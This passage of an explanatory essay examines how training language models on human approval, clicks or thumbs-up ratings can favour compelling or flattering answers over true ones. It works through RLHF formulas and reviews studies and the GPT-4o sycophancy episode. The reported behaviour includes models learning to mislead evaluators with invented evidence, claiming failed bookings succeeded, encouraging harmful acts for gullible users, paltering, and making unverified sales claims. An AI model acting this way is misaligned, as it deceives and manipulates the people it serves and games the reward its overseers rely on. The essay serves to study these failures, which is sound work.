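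Businesses also need accurate advice, but that doesn't remove their demand for persuasion. A company that uses a model to decide whether to expand into Spain loses money if the answer is convincing but wrong. The next day, the same company may want the most persuasive possible pitch for its investors. The demand for accuracy may also have a weaker effect on training, because it's easier to find out whether a client liked the advice than whether the advice worked.

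Another reply is that false claims can lead to refunds, lawsuits and a bad reputation, so a sensible business should want its sales agent to be honest. Tannenbaum's study gives this some support. Part of Javo's training taught it not to invent discounts or product features. Without that part, its score on a test of selling to simulated customers rose from 7.01 to 7.13 out of 10, but its score on a test that includes following a shop's policies fell from 73% to 58%. If those figures are right, honesty about products and prices reduces sales very little.

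But these costs discourage only claims that customers or regulators can prove false. A customer can demand a refund for a waterproof jacket that leaks. She is unlikely to find out that the shop's assistant gave a better jacket only a dull, one-sentence description, and that description may have been true. Lawsuits and refunds also come too late to affect a reward based on clicks. A developer could do better by rewarding sales minus later refunds, but this would still miss bad purchases that customers never realize were bad.

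The last reply is that a model can persuade others for its user without misleading the user, as when it writes the charity's fundraising letter. This is probably the best answer to the commercial argument, because it lets a developer sell persuasive writing and an honest assistant as one product. But it only works if training keeps the two kinds of behaviour separate. OpenAI failed to do this with a much less serious habit, when talk of goblins spread beyond the personality it had rewarded.

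In Meta's experiment, AdLlama learned from the clicks of people who read adverts, but the advertisers who used it also accepted more of its suggestions. The advertisers may simply have recognised better adverts, or text trained to attract readers may also attract the person deciding whether to use it. Researchers have tested the effects of commercial pressure more directly by training models to compete for simulated customers.

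### Advertising in chatbots

A shop's AI assistant talks to the people the shop wants to persuade. Advertising could make users of general chatbots targets of persuasion too. Salvi and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that major AI companies were already experimenting with sponsored content, although companies had earlier called advertising in chat "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort". Models are expensive to run, and their use has grown faster than revenue. Salvi and colleagues also cite estimates that 30% to 45% of American consumers use generative AI to research and compare products, and that about 23% made a purchase with its help in December 2025.

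This matters more if the advert affects the answer. In the experiment, sponsored books gained little unless the model argued for them, so a labelled advert next to an answer that ignores it may have only a small effect. Labels did little once the model was arguing for a book, so Salvi and colleagues suggest that regulators may need to require companies to keep recommendations separate from commercial goals and to have independent auditors check the instructions companies give their models.

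Those auditors would also need to look at training. A company could leave advertising out of its chatbot's instructions and still train the chatbot on data that include which answers led to a purchase. That would be what Meta did with AdLlama, except that no advertiser would read the text first and the chatbot would be persuading its own users.

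## How learning from human preferences can favour the compelling answer over the true one

Ordinary RLHF might be enough to train a chatbot that favours compelling answers, even without records of clicks or purchases, because the reward comes from people who read two answers and pick the one they think is better. Raters will usually pick the true answer if they can tell which one it is, but otherwise they have to go by how convincing each answer seems. If that happens often enough, training will indirectly select for compellingness, although nobody intended it.

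### From a rater's choice to a trained model

In RLHF, the reward model gives each answer a score, r. For two answers to the same question, A and B, the scores should predict the raters' choices through the Bradley-Terry formula, which Meta also used for its adverts:

P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Here exp(x) means e, about 2.718, raised to the power x. Only the gap between the two scores matters, and it equals the natural logarithm of the ratio of raters who picked A to raters who picked B.

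The developer then trains the language model to write high-scoring answers, with a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. The penalty is a number, b, multiplied by the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved from where they started. A small b lets the model change a lot in pursuit of a higher score. The best possible result of this trade-off has a simple form:

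new probability of an answer = starting probability × exp(r/b), rescaled so that all the probabilities add up to 1

Moving a little probability from one answer to another changes the average score in proportion to the difference in their scores, r. It also changes the penalty in proportion to b times the difference in how much their probabilities have already grown, measured as ln(new probability/starting probability). At the optimum, no such move helps, so r − b × ln(new/starting) must be the same for every answer. Rearranging this gives the formula.

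Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) use this result in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* to work out when RLHF makes a model endorse users' false beliefs more often. Training multiplies the starting probabilities, so an answer that the starting model never gives keeps a probability of zero, and a rare answer needs a large lead in score to become common. Other things being equal, the shift is largest where the starting model's probability is split about evenly between answers.

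### A worked example

In an invented example, a tenant asks whether she can stop paying rent until her landlord mends the boiler. The true answer is a hedged no, and the false answer is a confident yes with four numbered steps. The starting model gives each answer half the time.

A rater checks the facts with probability c and, after checking, always picks the true answer. A rater who doesn't check picks the compelling false answer with probability 0.8, so the false answer wins 0.8 × (1 − c) of the comparisons. The last column shows how often the model gives the false answer after training with b = 0.1.

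| Chance that a rater checks (c) | False answer wins | Reward gap in its favour | False answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 64% | 0.58 | 99.7% |
| 0.3 | 56% | 0.24 | 92% |
| 0.375 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 0.4 | 48% | −0.08 | 31% |
| 0.5 | 40% | −0.41 | 2% |

At c = 0.3, for example, the reward gap is ln(0.56/0.44), or 0.24. Dividing by b gives 2.4, and exp(2.4) is about 11. A model that was equally likely to give either answer before training therefore favours the false one by about 11 to 1 afterwards, giving it 92% of the time. The reward gap is zero at c = 0.375, where 0.8 × 0.625 is one half, and above that training favours the true answer.

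Training exaggerates whatever majority it starts from. A model that copied the raters' choices would give the false answer 56% of the time, which is also what the formula gives when b = 1. Training exaggerates a majority for the true answer just as much, so small changes near the tipping point have large effects. Raising c from 0.3 to 0.4 cuts the share of false answers from 92% to 31%.

The example assumes that everyone who checks finds the truth, and that a confident tone doesn't make raters less likely to check. It also assumes that the reward model reproduces the raters' choices exactly, that training reaches its optimum, and that only two answers are possible. None of these assumptions holds exactly in real training. The value of b is also arbitrary, and a larger value would shrink every effect in the table.

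The most important simplification is assuming that the compelling answer is always false. Suppose instead that a developer trains a model on 100 questions, and the compelling answer is true for 90 of them. At c = 0.3, raters pick the compelling answer 86% of the time on those 90 questions, and training makes the model almost certain to give it. On the other ten, false answers rise from 50% to 92%, as before. Overall accuracy rises from 50% to about 91%. Most tests would show a large improvement, even though the model had become far worse on a tenth of the questions.

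This version still assumes that the reward model scores each question separately. A cruder reward model might learn only that compelling answers win. At c = 0.5, raters prefer the truth on the ten awkward questions by 60% to 40%, but the compelling answer wins 85% of comparisons across all 100 questions. The crude reward model would therefore favour the compelling answer everywhere, and training would produce false answers to all ten awkward questions, even though raters usually preferred the true answer on every question. Real reward models presumably fall between these extremes.

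### Agreement with the user

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, studied what raters preferred in 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset published by Anthropic. They had GPT-4 compare each pair on 23 features, such as truthfulness and empathy, and fitted a statistical model to predict the raters' choices from these comparisons. Matching the user's views was consistently among the best predictors. But truthfulness also made an answer more likely to win, and no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about six percentage points.

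They then tested the most convincing false answers they could produce. For each of 266 common misconceptions, they generated 4,096 answers that agreed with the mistaken user and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. They used the reward model from the training of Claude 2, a 2023 model, to compare these answers with two kinds of true answer. This reward model scored the false answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. A correction that also explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the false answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the false answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

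Much of the 95% may therefore reflect a reasonable preference for answers with an explanation. The 45% is more worrying because both answers in those cases contained arguments.

Sharma and colleagues also showed the false answers and the explained corrections to crowdworkers who had no internet access. They usually chose the correction, though less reliably on harder misconceptions. The crowdworkers had not stated the misconceptions themselves, so flattery can't explain why they sometimes chose the false answer. Either it convinced them or they already believed it. The result is therefore closer to evidence about persuasion than about sycophancy.

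The raters and models in that study are from an earlier period. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) revisited the question in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, using three datasets, including the one from Anthropic. Their AI grader judged how far each answer agreed with the user and whether the user's claim deserved agreement. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the preferred answer was the more agreeable one than the less agreeable one.

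| Dataset | Who chose | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's HH-RLHF | Crowdworkers imagining they were the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public who use the site | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

In all three datasets, the most common outcome was a tie, with both answers agreeing with the user equally. In many categories where raters did favour agreement, the user was right. Bhattacharjee and colleagues conclude that these results weaken the simple explanation that raters like agreement and so teach models to flatter.

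That seems fair for the datasets as a whole, but the Chatbot Arena figures are less reassuring. Visitors to that site put their own questions to two models and vote for the better answer. They favoured agreement especially strongly when a moral or interpersonal claim was invalid, and about twice as strongly on high-stakes claims as on low-stakes ones. In Anthropic's dataset, stakes had the opposite effect. The raters' role and the mix of questions seem to matter a great deal, so training on votes from ordinary users may produce a different model from training on the judgements of hired annotators.

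A weak preference can also have a strong effect. Leaving out ties, the more agreeable answer won about 59% of comparisons in the first two datasets. In the invented example, 56% was enough to lead to 92% false answers. This doesn't predict what a trained model would do, because real answers differ in many other ways that affect their scores. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained no model on these data, but they warn that a dataset full of valid claims could teach a model a general link between agreement and reward. The crude reward model in the example similarly learned to favour compelling answers everywhere.

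The same pattern appears in a milder form in personal advice. *ELEPHANT* (2025) examined 1,404 requests for advice from three other preference datasets. The preferred answers offered more emotional validation and used more indirect language than the rejected ones, but did not differ from them on two other measures of sycophancy.

### How reward models score agreement

A reward model's scores may not match the preferences of the people whose choices it was trained on, so Shapira and colleagues tested several public reward models. They added pressure from a mistaken user to factual questions, using statements such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". For each question, they generated 64 answers that accepted the user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30% to 40% of questions, the answers that accepted the mistake scored higher on average.

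On most questions, then, these reward models favoured the truth. Shapira and colleagues had a model write several answers to each question and kept the highest-scoring one. With more candidates, agreement with the user's mistake rose on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher and fell on the others, as the formula predicts. An average over the whole dataset would hide this pattern, because the same reward model favoured the truth on some questions and the user's mistake on others.

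One suggested explanation for raters' bias is that raters may share the user's misconception. If so, the bias should be strongest when the person who asked the question also judges the answers, as chatbot users do. This is a conjecture, but it would fit the large Chatbot Arena figure for invalid moral claims.

### Assertiveness

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether a confident tone hides mistakes. They instructed models to write cautiously, normally or assertively. They then asked crowdworkers to mark answers that contained factual errors, and told them to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers also checked a sample of the answers more carefully themselves.

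| Style | Answers crowdworkers marked as false | Answers the researchers marked as false |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| Normal | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

Crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the assertive answers, which actually contained the most. If every error they marked was real, they caught more than half of the errors in cautious answers, about a fifth in normal ones and about one in eleven in assertive ones. These figures are rough because the researchers knew what they were testing and checked only a sample. The cautious answers also tended to be shorter, which left less room for mistakes.

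The worked example assumed that c stayed the same however an answer sounded. Hosking and colleagues' results suggest that confidence lowers c, so an assertive tone would help a false answer both by appealing to raters who don't check and by making raters less likely to find the error. On these figures, a change of tone could be enough to cross the tipping point, although finding an error isn't quite the same as choosing the other answer.

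Separate groups of raters gave answers an overall quality score. Factual errors lowered these scores, but much less than refusing to answer did. Assertive answers scored higher (correlation 0.68), perhaps partly because good answers also sound more assertive. Some impressive features were harmless or even useful. The researchers counted fewer factual errors in answers written in complex, technical language than in those written in very simple language, so a rater would have been right to trust the technical answers more.

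The models in this study are several generations old, and newer models' answers may contain fewer errors that are also harder to spot. That would affect c, since a rater who finds almost no mistakes has less reason to keep looking, but the experiment can't show how.

### Length, formatting and leaderboards

Hosking and colleagues also found that raters preferred longer answers, until the text became repetitive. Formatting seemed to matter even to the professional graders in OpenAI's 2025 GDPval test.

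Raters may have good reasons for these preferences, since a longer answer may explain more and a clear table can save the reader time. But length also lets a model make more claims, and raters may feel well informed whether or not those claims are true, as participants did in the 2026 experiments.

Chatbot Arena has to deal with this because it is also a public leaderboard. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula to rank models by visitors' votes, with one score for each model instead of one for each answer. Since 2024, it has also published rankings that correct for style, meaning the length of answers and formatting such as headings, bold text and lists. In its simplest form, the correction adds one term to the formula:

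P(A preferred to B) = 1/(1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B) + s × d)))

Here d is the difference in style between the two answers, such as how much longer A is than B, and s is the weight that best fits all the votes. Suppose the longer of two otherwise equal answers wins 60% of votes. A model that beats its rivals 60% of the time only by writing longer answers would get the same corrected score as they do, because the length term accounts for its entire advantage.

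Correcting a ranking for answer length and formatting can take away credit that a model deserves, if its answers are longer because they contain more useful information. It also covers only what a program can easily count, so a false answer of ordinary length and formatting keeps the votes it won by sounding confident or agreeing with the voter. The correction doesn't change the votes themselves, so a developer who trains on them would have to make a similar correction in the reward model.

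### Over-optimisation

A reward model learns from a limited number of comparisons, so it scores some answers wrongly. Over-optimisation happens when a language model is trained so heavily to maximise this score that it mainly learns to produce answers the reward model overrates. The score keeps rising while the answers get worse, even by the raters' own standards.

Suppose that one answer in 1,000 contains an odd phrase that a reward model overrates by one point. With b = 1, training makes the phrase about three times as common, which would be hard to notice. With b = 0.1, training multiplies the odds by about 22,000, and the phrase appears in 96% of answers. Generating many answers and picking the one the reward model scores highest has a similar effect. The chosen answer will contain the phrase 0.4% of the time with four candidates and 98% of the time with 4,096.

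Over-optimisation made Meta's advert writer produce repetitive or irrelevant adverts when training went on too long. Such adverts aren't persuasive, so over-optimisation doesn't necessarily select for persuasion. The tenant example shows a different problem, because the reward model copied the raters perfectly and the false answer still won. Collecting more comparisons from the same raters would reduce over-optimisation but not the problem in the tenant example.

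Sharma and colleagues told a model to agree with users' misconceptions and generated 4,096 answers for each one. Picking the answer that Claude 2's reward model scored highest reduced agreement overall. On the hardest misconceptions, however, the chosen answer still endorsed the mistake about 75% of the time, compared with about 25% for an ideal scorer that always prefers a truthful answer. For about half of these misconceptions, the model had produced a truthful answer, but the reward model scored a false one higher. It is hard to tell whether the reward model misjudged the truthful answers or learned accurately from raters who also struggled with difficult misconceptions.

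### Barnes's argument about feedback

Beth Barnes, then a researcher at OpenAI, argued in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021) that persuasion is much easier to train for than correct explanation. A developer can find out whether an answer persuaded someone just by asking them, but may need an expert in the subject to find out whether it was correct. Barnes estimated that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour for 30 million ten-minute conversations, after which they would report their opinions.

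Hackenburg and colleagues' reward model for persuasion has since supported the first half of this argument, and it needed far fewer conversations than that.

Barnes also expected the difference to matter when nobody is trying to build a persuasive model. A company that trains on simple customer feedback will tend to get a model that tells people what they want to hear. In one of her scenarios, assistants earn the best ratings on controversial topics by making a compelling case for the user's existing view and a weak one for the opposing view. Ratings would still favour accuracy where users can check the answer, as with directions to a restaurant.

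She also doubted the signal, because what people say straight after a conversation may not be what they believe, and it reveals little about what they will think or do later. The follow-up to the 2026 experiments suggests she was right, since most of the AI's effect had disappeared within months. A model trained on immediate reactions might become very good at producing agreement that doesn't last. Since raters usually give only an immediate reaction, there is reason to doubt that training would produce lasting persuasion, but this doesn't suggest that it would produce true answers.

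A reader's comment on the essay adds that the difference is greatest in philosophy. Anyone can say whether a philosophical argument persuaded them, but experts don't agree on what would make it correct, so hiring better raters may not help.

Raters also mark answers down for errors they notice, which is the main reason to expect less trouble than Barnes's argument suggests. In the data that Sharma and colleagues analysed, truthful answers were more likely to be preferred, and their crowdworkers usually chose the explained correction over the convincing falsehood. A developer can also make raters more careful. In Hosking and colleagues' experiments, people who first checked an answer for specific errors gave most of those errors more weight in their overall score.

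Shapira and colleagues show that answers agreeing with the user can win most comparisons and still earn a lower average reward, because a few heavy defeats can outweigh many narrow wins. Glaring mistakes that nearly every rater rejects can therefore keep training from favouring false answers, at least when training optimises only weakly for reward. Under strong optimisation, the highest-scoring false answers matter more than the average.

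A last invented example shows how this can happen even with careful raters. Out of every 100 answers from the starting model, 50 are true, 40 contain a plausible error and 10 contain a glaring one. Raters choose the plausible error over the truth 55% of the time, and the glaring error only 10%. Overall, they choose the true answer in 54% of its comparisons with false ones. With b = 5, training slightly reduces the share of false answers. With b = 0.1, it removes nearly all the glaring errors but makes the plausible ones so common that 86% of answers are false.

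Raters in this example penalised the errors they noticed, and the model learned to stop making them. The result depended on the errors they missed. If raters had chosen the plausible error 45% of the time instead of 55%, the same training would have left only about 10% of answers false.

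## What models learn when approval is rewarded: the experiments

In theory, training on approval can make a model's errors more convincing without making its answers more accurate. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested whether this happens when real people judge the answers.

### Wrong answers that more people accept

Wen and colleagues used two tasks with known answers. In the reading task, the model chose between two possible answers to a question about a story of roughly 5,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process) and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program, which counted as correct if it passed all of the task's unit tests (34 on average).

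The researchers started with two small open models that had learned these tasks by imitation, then trained them with RLHF. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts on similar arguments and one trained on votes from Chatbot Arena. They didn't have enough human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest unit tests. In a pilot study, people had mostly checked programs with a few simple tests of their own.

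They then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten programming students, who had ten minutes and could run the programs. These evaluators earned more for correct judgements and didn't know whether an answer came from before or after RLHF. The table shows how their judgements changed. The last column covers only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

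| Task and reward | Change in approval | Evaluators' error rate | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. In the first row, evaluators did worse than chance. They weren't trying less hard, since the readers used their full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after training.

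The reading model made up evidence both before and after RLHF. Before training, the invented evidence was sometimes irrelevant, and an argument might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other. After training, the arguments were consistent and the invented statistics looked authoritative. The programming model's code became harder to read after training, so evaluators relied more on their own tests, and wrong programs could pass all of them. In one example, the trained model's wrong program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8% of the task's full set. Before training, the model's wrong program had passed 58.3%, but its error was easy to find.

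The reading results show that the model persuaded evaluators, because more of them came to believe that a false answer was true. Flattery can't explain this, since the evaluators had not told the model what they thought. The programming results are a less typical case of persuasion, because the model made no argument. Evaluators believed its programs were correct because the programs passed their checks.

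### Whether missing text caused the result

*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, began as an attempt to build on this work. They examined the code for the reading task and found that it cut each story to 482 tokens before giving it to the model during training. They used GPT-4o to check the shortened stories, and it classified 86% to 88% of the examples as no longer containing enough information to answer the question. The reward model was given the question, both answers and the argument, but none of the story.

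A model in this position can rarely learn to answer correctly, but it can learn to make its answers sound right. In the tenant example from the last section, the equivalent would be a rater who almost never checks the facts. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the training, their models picked the same letter about 98% of the time instead of choosing between the answers.

They then reran the Chatbot Arena version, giving both the model and the reward model the whole story. They also switched to a newer model, Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. This time accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, so access to the whole story seems to explain most of the improvement.

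This is strong evidence that the original set-up kept the model from learning to answer correctly. It is weaker evidence about persuasion, because Chandna and colleagues didn't repeat the human evaluation. We don't know whether people would have accepted more of the 28% of answers that were still wrong. Chandna and colleagues also count reward hacking as absent when accuracy doesn't fall, as in their run with shortened stories. But Wen and colleagues claimed only that approval rose without a matching rise in correctness, which could still be true of a run where accuracy hardly changes.

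*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, includes a reply from the original team. They say that popular training software often truncates text, and that companies with less computing power than the leading labs may have the same problem. They also say they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document.

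The second defence seems reasonable, since people often judge summaries of documents they haven't read. The first is harder to accept, because a developer who wanted a model to answer questions about a story would presumably notice that the model couldn't see most of it. The original paper doesn't mention either feature and presents its training as standard practice.

The programming result is more robust. Training cut off roughly a third of the task descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense code, but Chandna and colleagues say they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect. The experiment as a whole shows that training can make errors more convincing to real people when the reward doesn't distinguish true from false, but not how often ordinary RLHF has that effect.

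### Training on simulated users' thumbs

A hired rater is usually anonymous to the model, but users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested what a model learns when its reward comes from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of users, who were played by other language models. The researchers trained Llama 3 8B to imitate conversations that got a thumbs-up and avoid those that got a thumbs-down, collected new conversations with the updated model, and repeated the process.

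| Setting | What tended to earn a thumbs-up | What the model learned | Kind of behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Support for something harmful the user wants to do, such as taking drugs | To encourage it | Sycophancy |
| Booking a trip | A booking that seems to have worked | To claim that a failed booking had succeeded | Deception |
| Advice on a risky choice | The user goes ahead and enjoys it | To leave out the risks | Persuasion, through selective facts |
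| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree with even extreme views | Sycophancy |

The model had already received safety training and at first behaved well in most of these conversations, but it learned the harmful behaviour within a few rounds. The advice setting is the closest to ordinary persuasion, because the simulated users were undecided and training the model made them much more likely to take the harmful action. However, Williams and colleagues acknowledge that the feedback in this setting was unrealistic.

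In another test, only 2% of the simulated therapy users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to encourage those users and still gave appropriate advice to the other 98%. It could tell them apart by their background descriptions, which suggested that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but the result also held when the descriptions didn't suggest this. A developer who looked only at average behaviour would probably miss the problem. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity often showed no difference between the trained models and the originals.

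The researchers also tried to prevent the problem by mixing ordinary safety data into the training. This barely reduced the harmful therapy advice, even when safety data made up 75% of the total, but it improved the model's scores on the standard tests. They then had GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking setting, the model stopped claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, a lie that users would eventually discover. Instead, it began to talk users out of the trip, for example by asking if they really wanted to visit New York in such weather, and users might never notice this persuasion.

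The researchers wrote the instructions for the simulated users and chose settings where they expected trouble, so this study can't be used to estimate how many real people reward bad advice. It does show that a model can learn during training to find and exploit those people, even if they are rare.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

About five months later, OpenAI ran into a milder version of this problem with real users. On 25 April 2025, it updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* explains that the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In a passage quoted by Futurism's *Flattening Flattery*, OpenAI says the changes weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

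Users noticed that ChatGPT had started to flatter them. OpenAI's description of the behavior also includes "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". If someone is wondering whether to quit their job and a chatbot urges them to do it today, that is persuasion, even though it is also what they want to hear.

OpenAI had put the update through its usual tests before release, including automated evaluations, conversations with internal experts (which it calls "vibe checks") and an A/B test, in which a small number of users try the new version. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, testers were told to focus on tone and style, and their instructions didn't explicitly mention sycophancy. Some of them thought the model seemed slightly off, but users in the A/B test liked it, and OpenAI released it.

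The A/B test was a poor check on this change. It measured thumbs-up ratings, preferences between answers and how much people used the model. A model that has learned to win approval should do well on those measures, whatever else it has learned.

OpenAI withdrew the update within a week. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it would change its training methods and the model's standing instructions to steer the model away from sycophancy, and add guardrails for honesty. *GPT 4o sycophancy post mortem*, a commentary on the company's account, adds that OpenAI was extending its safety checks to cover misbehaviour by the model itself. Until then, the checks had mostly covered malicious users and high-stakes subjects such as suicide.

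This episode is valuable evidence because it involved real users and a leading company's own training, but it wasn't a controlled experiment. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, each of which had looked beneficial alone, may have together contributed to the sycophancy, so it's hard to say how much of it the thumbs reward caused by itself.

The episode also doesn't explain why the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was so much more persuasive about politics than the August 2024 version. OpenAI says it introduced the thumbs reward in the April update, so the March version's gain must have come from something else.

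### False claims from a model that knows better

A model that makes more false claims after training may have become confused about the facts, or it may still have the right information but no longer report it. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tried to distinguish between these two explanations in *Machine Bullshit*. The title uses the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's term for speech produced without regard for whether it is true.

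Their main setting was a simulated shop where the assistant had a table of product features and the customer could see only the prices. If a customer wanted a phone that supports 5G, the table might show that the cheapest phone has it, show that it doesn't, or leave the entry blank. The researchers compared models before and after RLHF that rewarded the customer's immediate satisfaction.

Training made Llama 3 8B more likely to claim that the cheapest product had the feature, whether or not it did. The rate of such claims rose from 11.8% to 67.9% when the model's table showed that the product lacked the feature, from 20.9% to 84.5% when the entry was blank, and from 87.5% to 97.8% when the product had the feature.

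To estimate what the model believed, the researchers gave it a multiple-choice question about the product and recorded the probability it put on each answer. They then calculated a "Bullshit Index":

Bullshit Index = 1 − |r|

Here r is the correlation between p, the probability the model gives to a statement, and y, which is 1 if the model asserts the statement to the customer and 0 if it doesn't. The index is near 0 when the model's claims closely follow its beliefs and near 1 when the two are unrelated. A model that always asserts the opposite of what it believes also scores near 0, because its claims still depend on its beliefs.

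Say a model gives five jackets a 90% chance of being waterproof and another five a 10% chance. It tells customers that four of the first five and one of the second five are waterproof. The correlation between its probabilities and its claims is 0.6, so the index is 0.4. After training, it tells them that all of the first five and four of the second five are waterproof. The correlation falls to 0.33 and the index rises to 0.67.

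That increase of 0.27 is close to the 0.285 that Liang and colleagues measured. In their study, the models' beliefs about the products changed much less than the models' claims did. The training had therefore mostly weakened the connection between what a model believed and what it told customers, which counts as deception. Even so, more than 80% of responses got the top satisfaction rating after training, which the researchers report as a 48% increase.

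Liang and colleagues also had an AI grader look for "paltering", which means misleading people with statements that are literally true. For example, a financial adviser who praises a fund but doesn't mention its exit charge is paltering. Paltering rose by 57.8% in the shop after training, and by about 4% to 8% in two other sets of questions. The shop seems to exaggerate the effect, probably because the customer there can check only the price.

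Paltering also became more harmful. The researchers estimated how much worse evaluators' decisions were when the assistant they had talked to paltered. On their scale, the loss grew from 0.49 before training to 0.89 afterwards. This suggests that the trained model's misleading statements changed what people chose as well as how satisfied they felt. But the result is a correlation, and the labels are uncertain because people agreed very little about which answers counted as each kind of bullshit, although the AI grader matched the majority view 70% to 90% of the time.

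Models can also be led to make more unverified claims without further training. When the researchers told GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to serve a company's interests as well as the user's, these claims rose by about 26% in both.

### Competing for customers, voters and followers

In the shop experiment, the reward was how satisfied the customer felt. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, came closer to real commercial pressure by rewarding models for beating a competitor. Qwen3 8B and Llama 3.1 8B wrote sales pitches for Amazon products, campaign statements for political candidates and social media posts about news articles. GPT-4o-mini played an audience of 20 people with different personalities, who read two versions of each message, commented on them and chose the one they preferred.

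El and Zou trained the models to imitate the winning versions. In a second method, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments, which might explain why a message had won. GPT-4o then compared each message with the product description, biography or article it was based on and looked for false or misleading claims. The table gives the results of the second method. A win rate of 50% would mean the trained model did no better than the original model.

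| Task | Model | Win rate against the original | False or misleading messages before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The best-known figure from this study is a 188.6% increase in disinformation, based on the share of Qwen's social media posts that contained it rising from 1.7% to 4.8%. The increase is real, but the percentage makes a change of about three percentage points sound more dramatic than it is. Qwen also produced about four more misleading sales pitches among 1,024 products.

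Some of the errors were small. The trained model advertised a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't include the material. In a post about a bombing, the model changed the number of deaths from at least 78 to 80. The models made these errors even though El and Zou had told them to stay truthful.

The paper describes the results as a bargain in which models win by becoming less honest. The table only partly supports this. Qwen made more misleading sales claims but won barely more often, while Llama's posts won more often and became more accurate. Models may learn to make false claims along with whatever makes a message appealing, and the false claims themselves may do little to persuade. That would fit the study of 19 models, which found no additional link between inaccurate claims and persuasion.

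El and Zou checked one result with real people. They showed participants pairs of product descriptions from Llama and asked which would make them more likely to buy the product. Participants chose the trained model's version in 520 of 925 cases, or 56.2%. The simulated audience had chosen that version 55.9% of the time, so in this case the simulation closely predicted the human result.

This is some evidence that the training made the model more persuasive to people, although people who say a description is more appealing won't necessarily spend money. Like Meta's training on clicks, this training is closer to direct than indirect selection.

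### Persuasion that nobody asked for

A model trained to write persuasive arguments might also start to push its views on people who just want to talk. Chang, Ho and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Emergent Persuasion*, first released in December 2025. They trained Qwen2.5 7B to imitate about 1,000 persuasive arguments on harmless topics from Anthropic's 2024 study, after removing those written with deliberately false claims.

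They then gave the model 600 new claims and a simulated user who doubted each one. They told the model to respond to the user but did not mention persuasion, and they counted how often its first reply tried to convince the user that the claim was true.

After training, the rate of attempts to argue for conspiracy theories rose from 23% to 59%. It also rose from 59% to 72% for harmless opinions, from 25% to 33% for claims that would undermine human control of AI, and from 0% to 4% for plainly harmful acts, such as kidnapping. It hardly changed for controversial issues. The training had included no conspiracy theories or harmful acts, so the habit of arguing had spread beyond the topics used in training.

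A simple explanation may be that the model learned to treat any claim as something to argue for. In the training examples, the user stated a claim and the model replied with an argument about it, and the test also gave the model a claim to reply to. A test in which users asked ordinary questions would show whether the model had learned a wider tendency to persuade.

Unlike most persuasion experiments, this study measures a model's propensity to persuade, by counting its attempts. It doesn't test whether they work. The model learned by imitation rather than from rewards for approval, so the results are more relevant to a company that trains an assistant on sales conversations than to one that trains on thumbs-up ratings.

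Chang and colleagues got a larger effect when they trained the model on examples of a stereotypically evil assistant. It then argued for plainly harmful acts in 82% of cases, and the rate at which it argued for harmless facts fell from 91% to 6%. Adjusting the model's internal activity towards evil, sycophantic or hallucinating personalities, without retraining it, made no consistent difference.

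### How much of this is indirect selection

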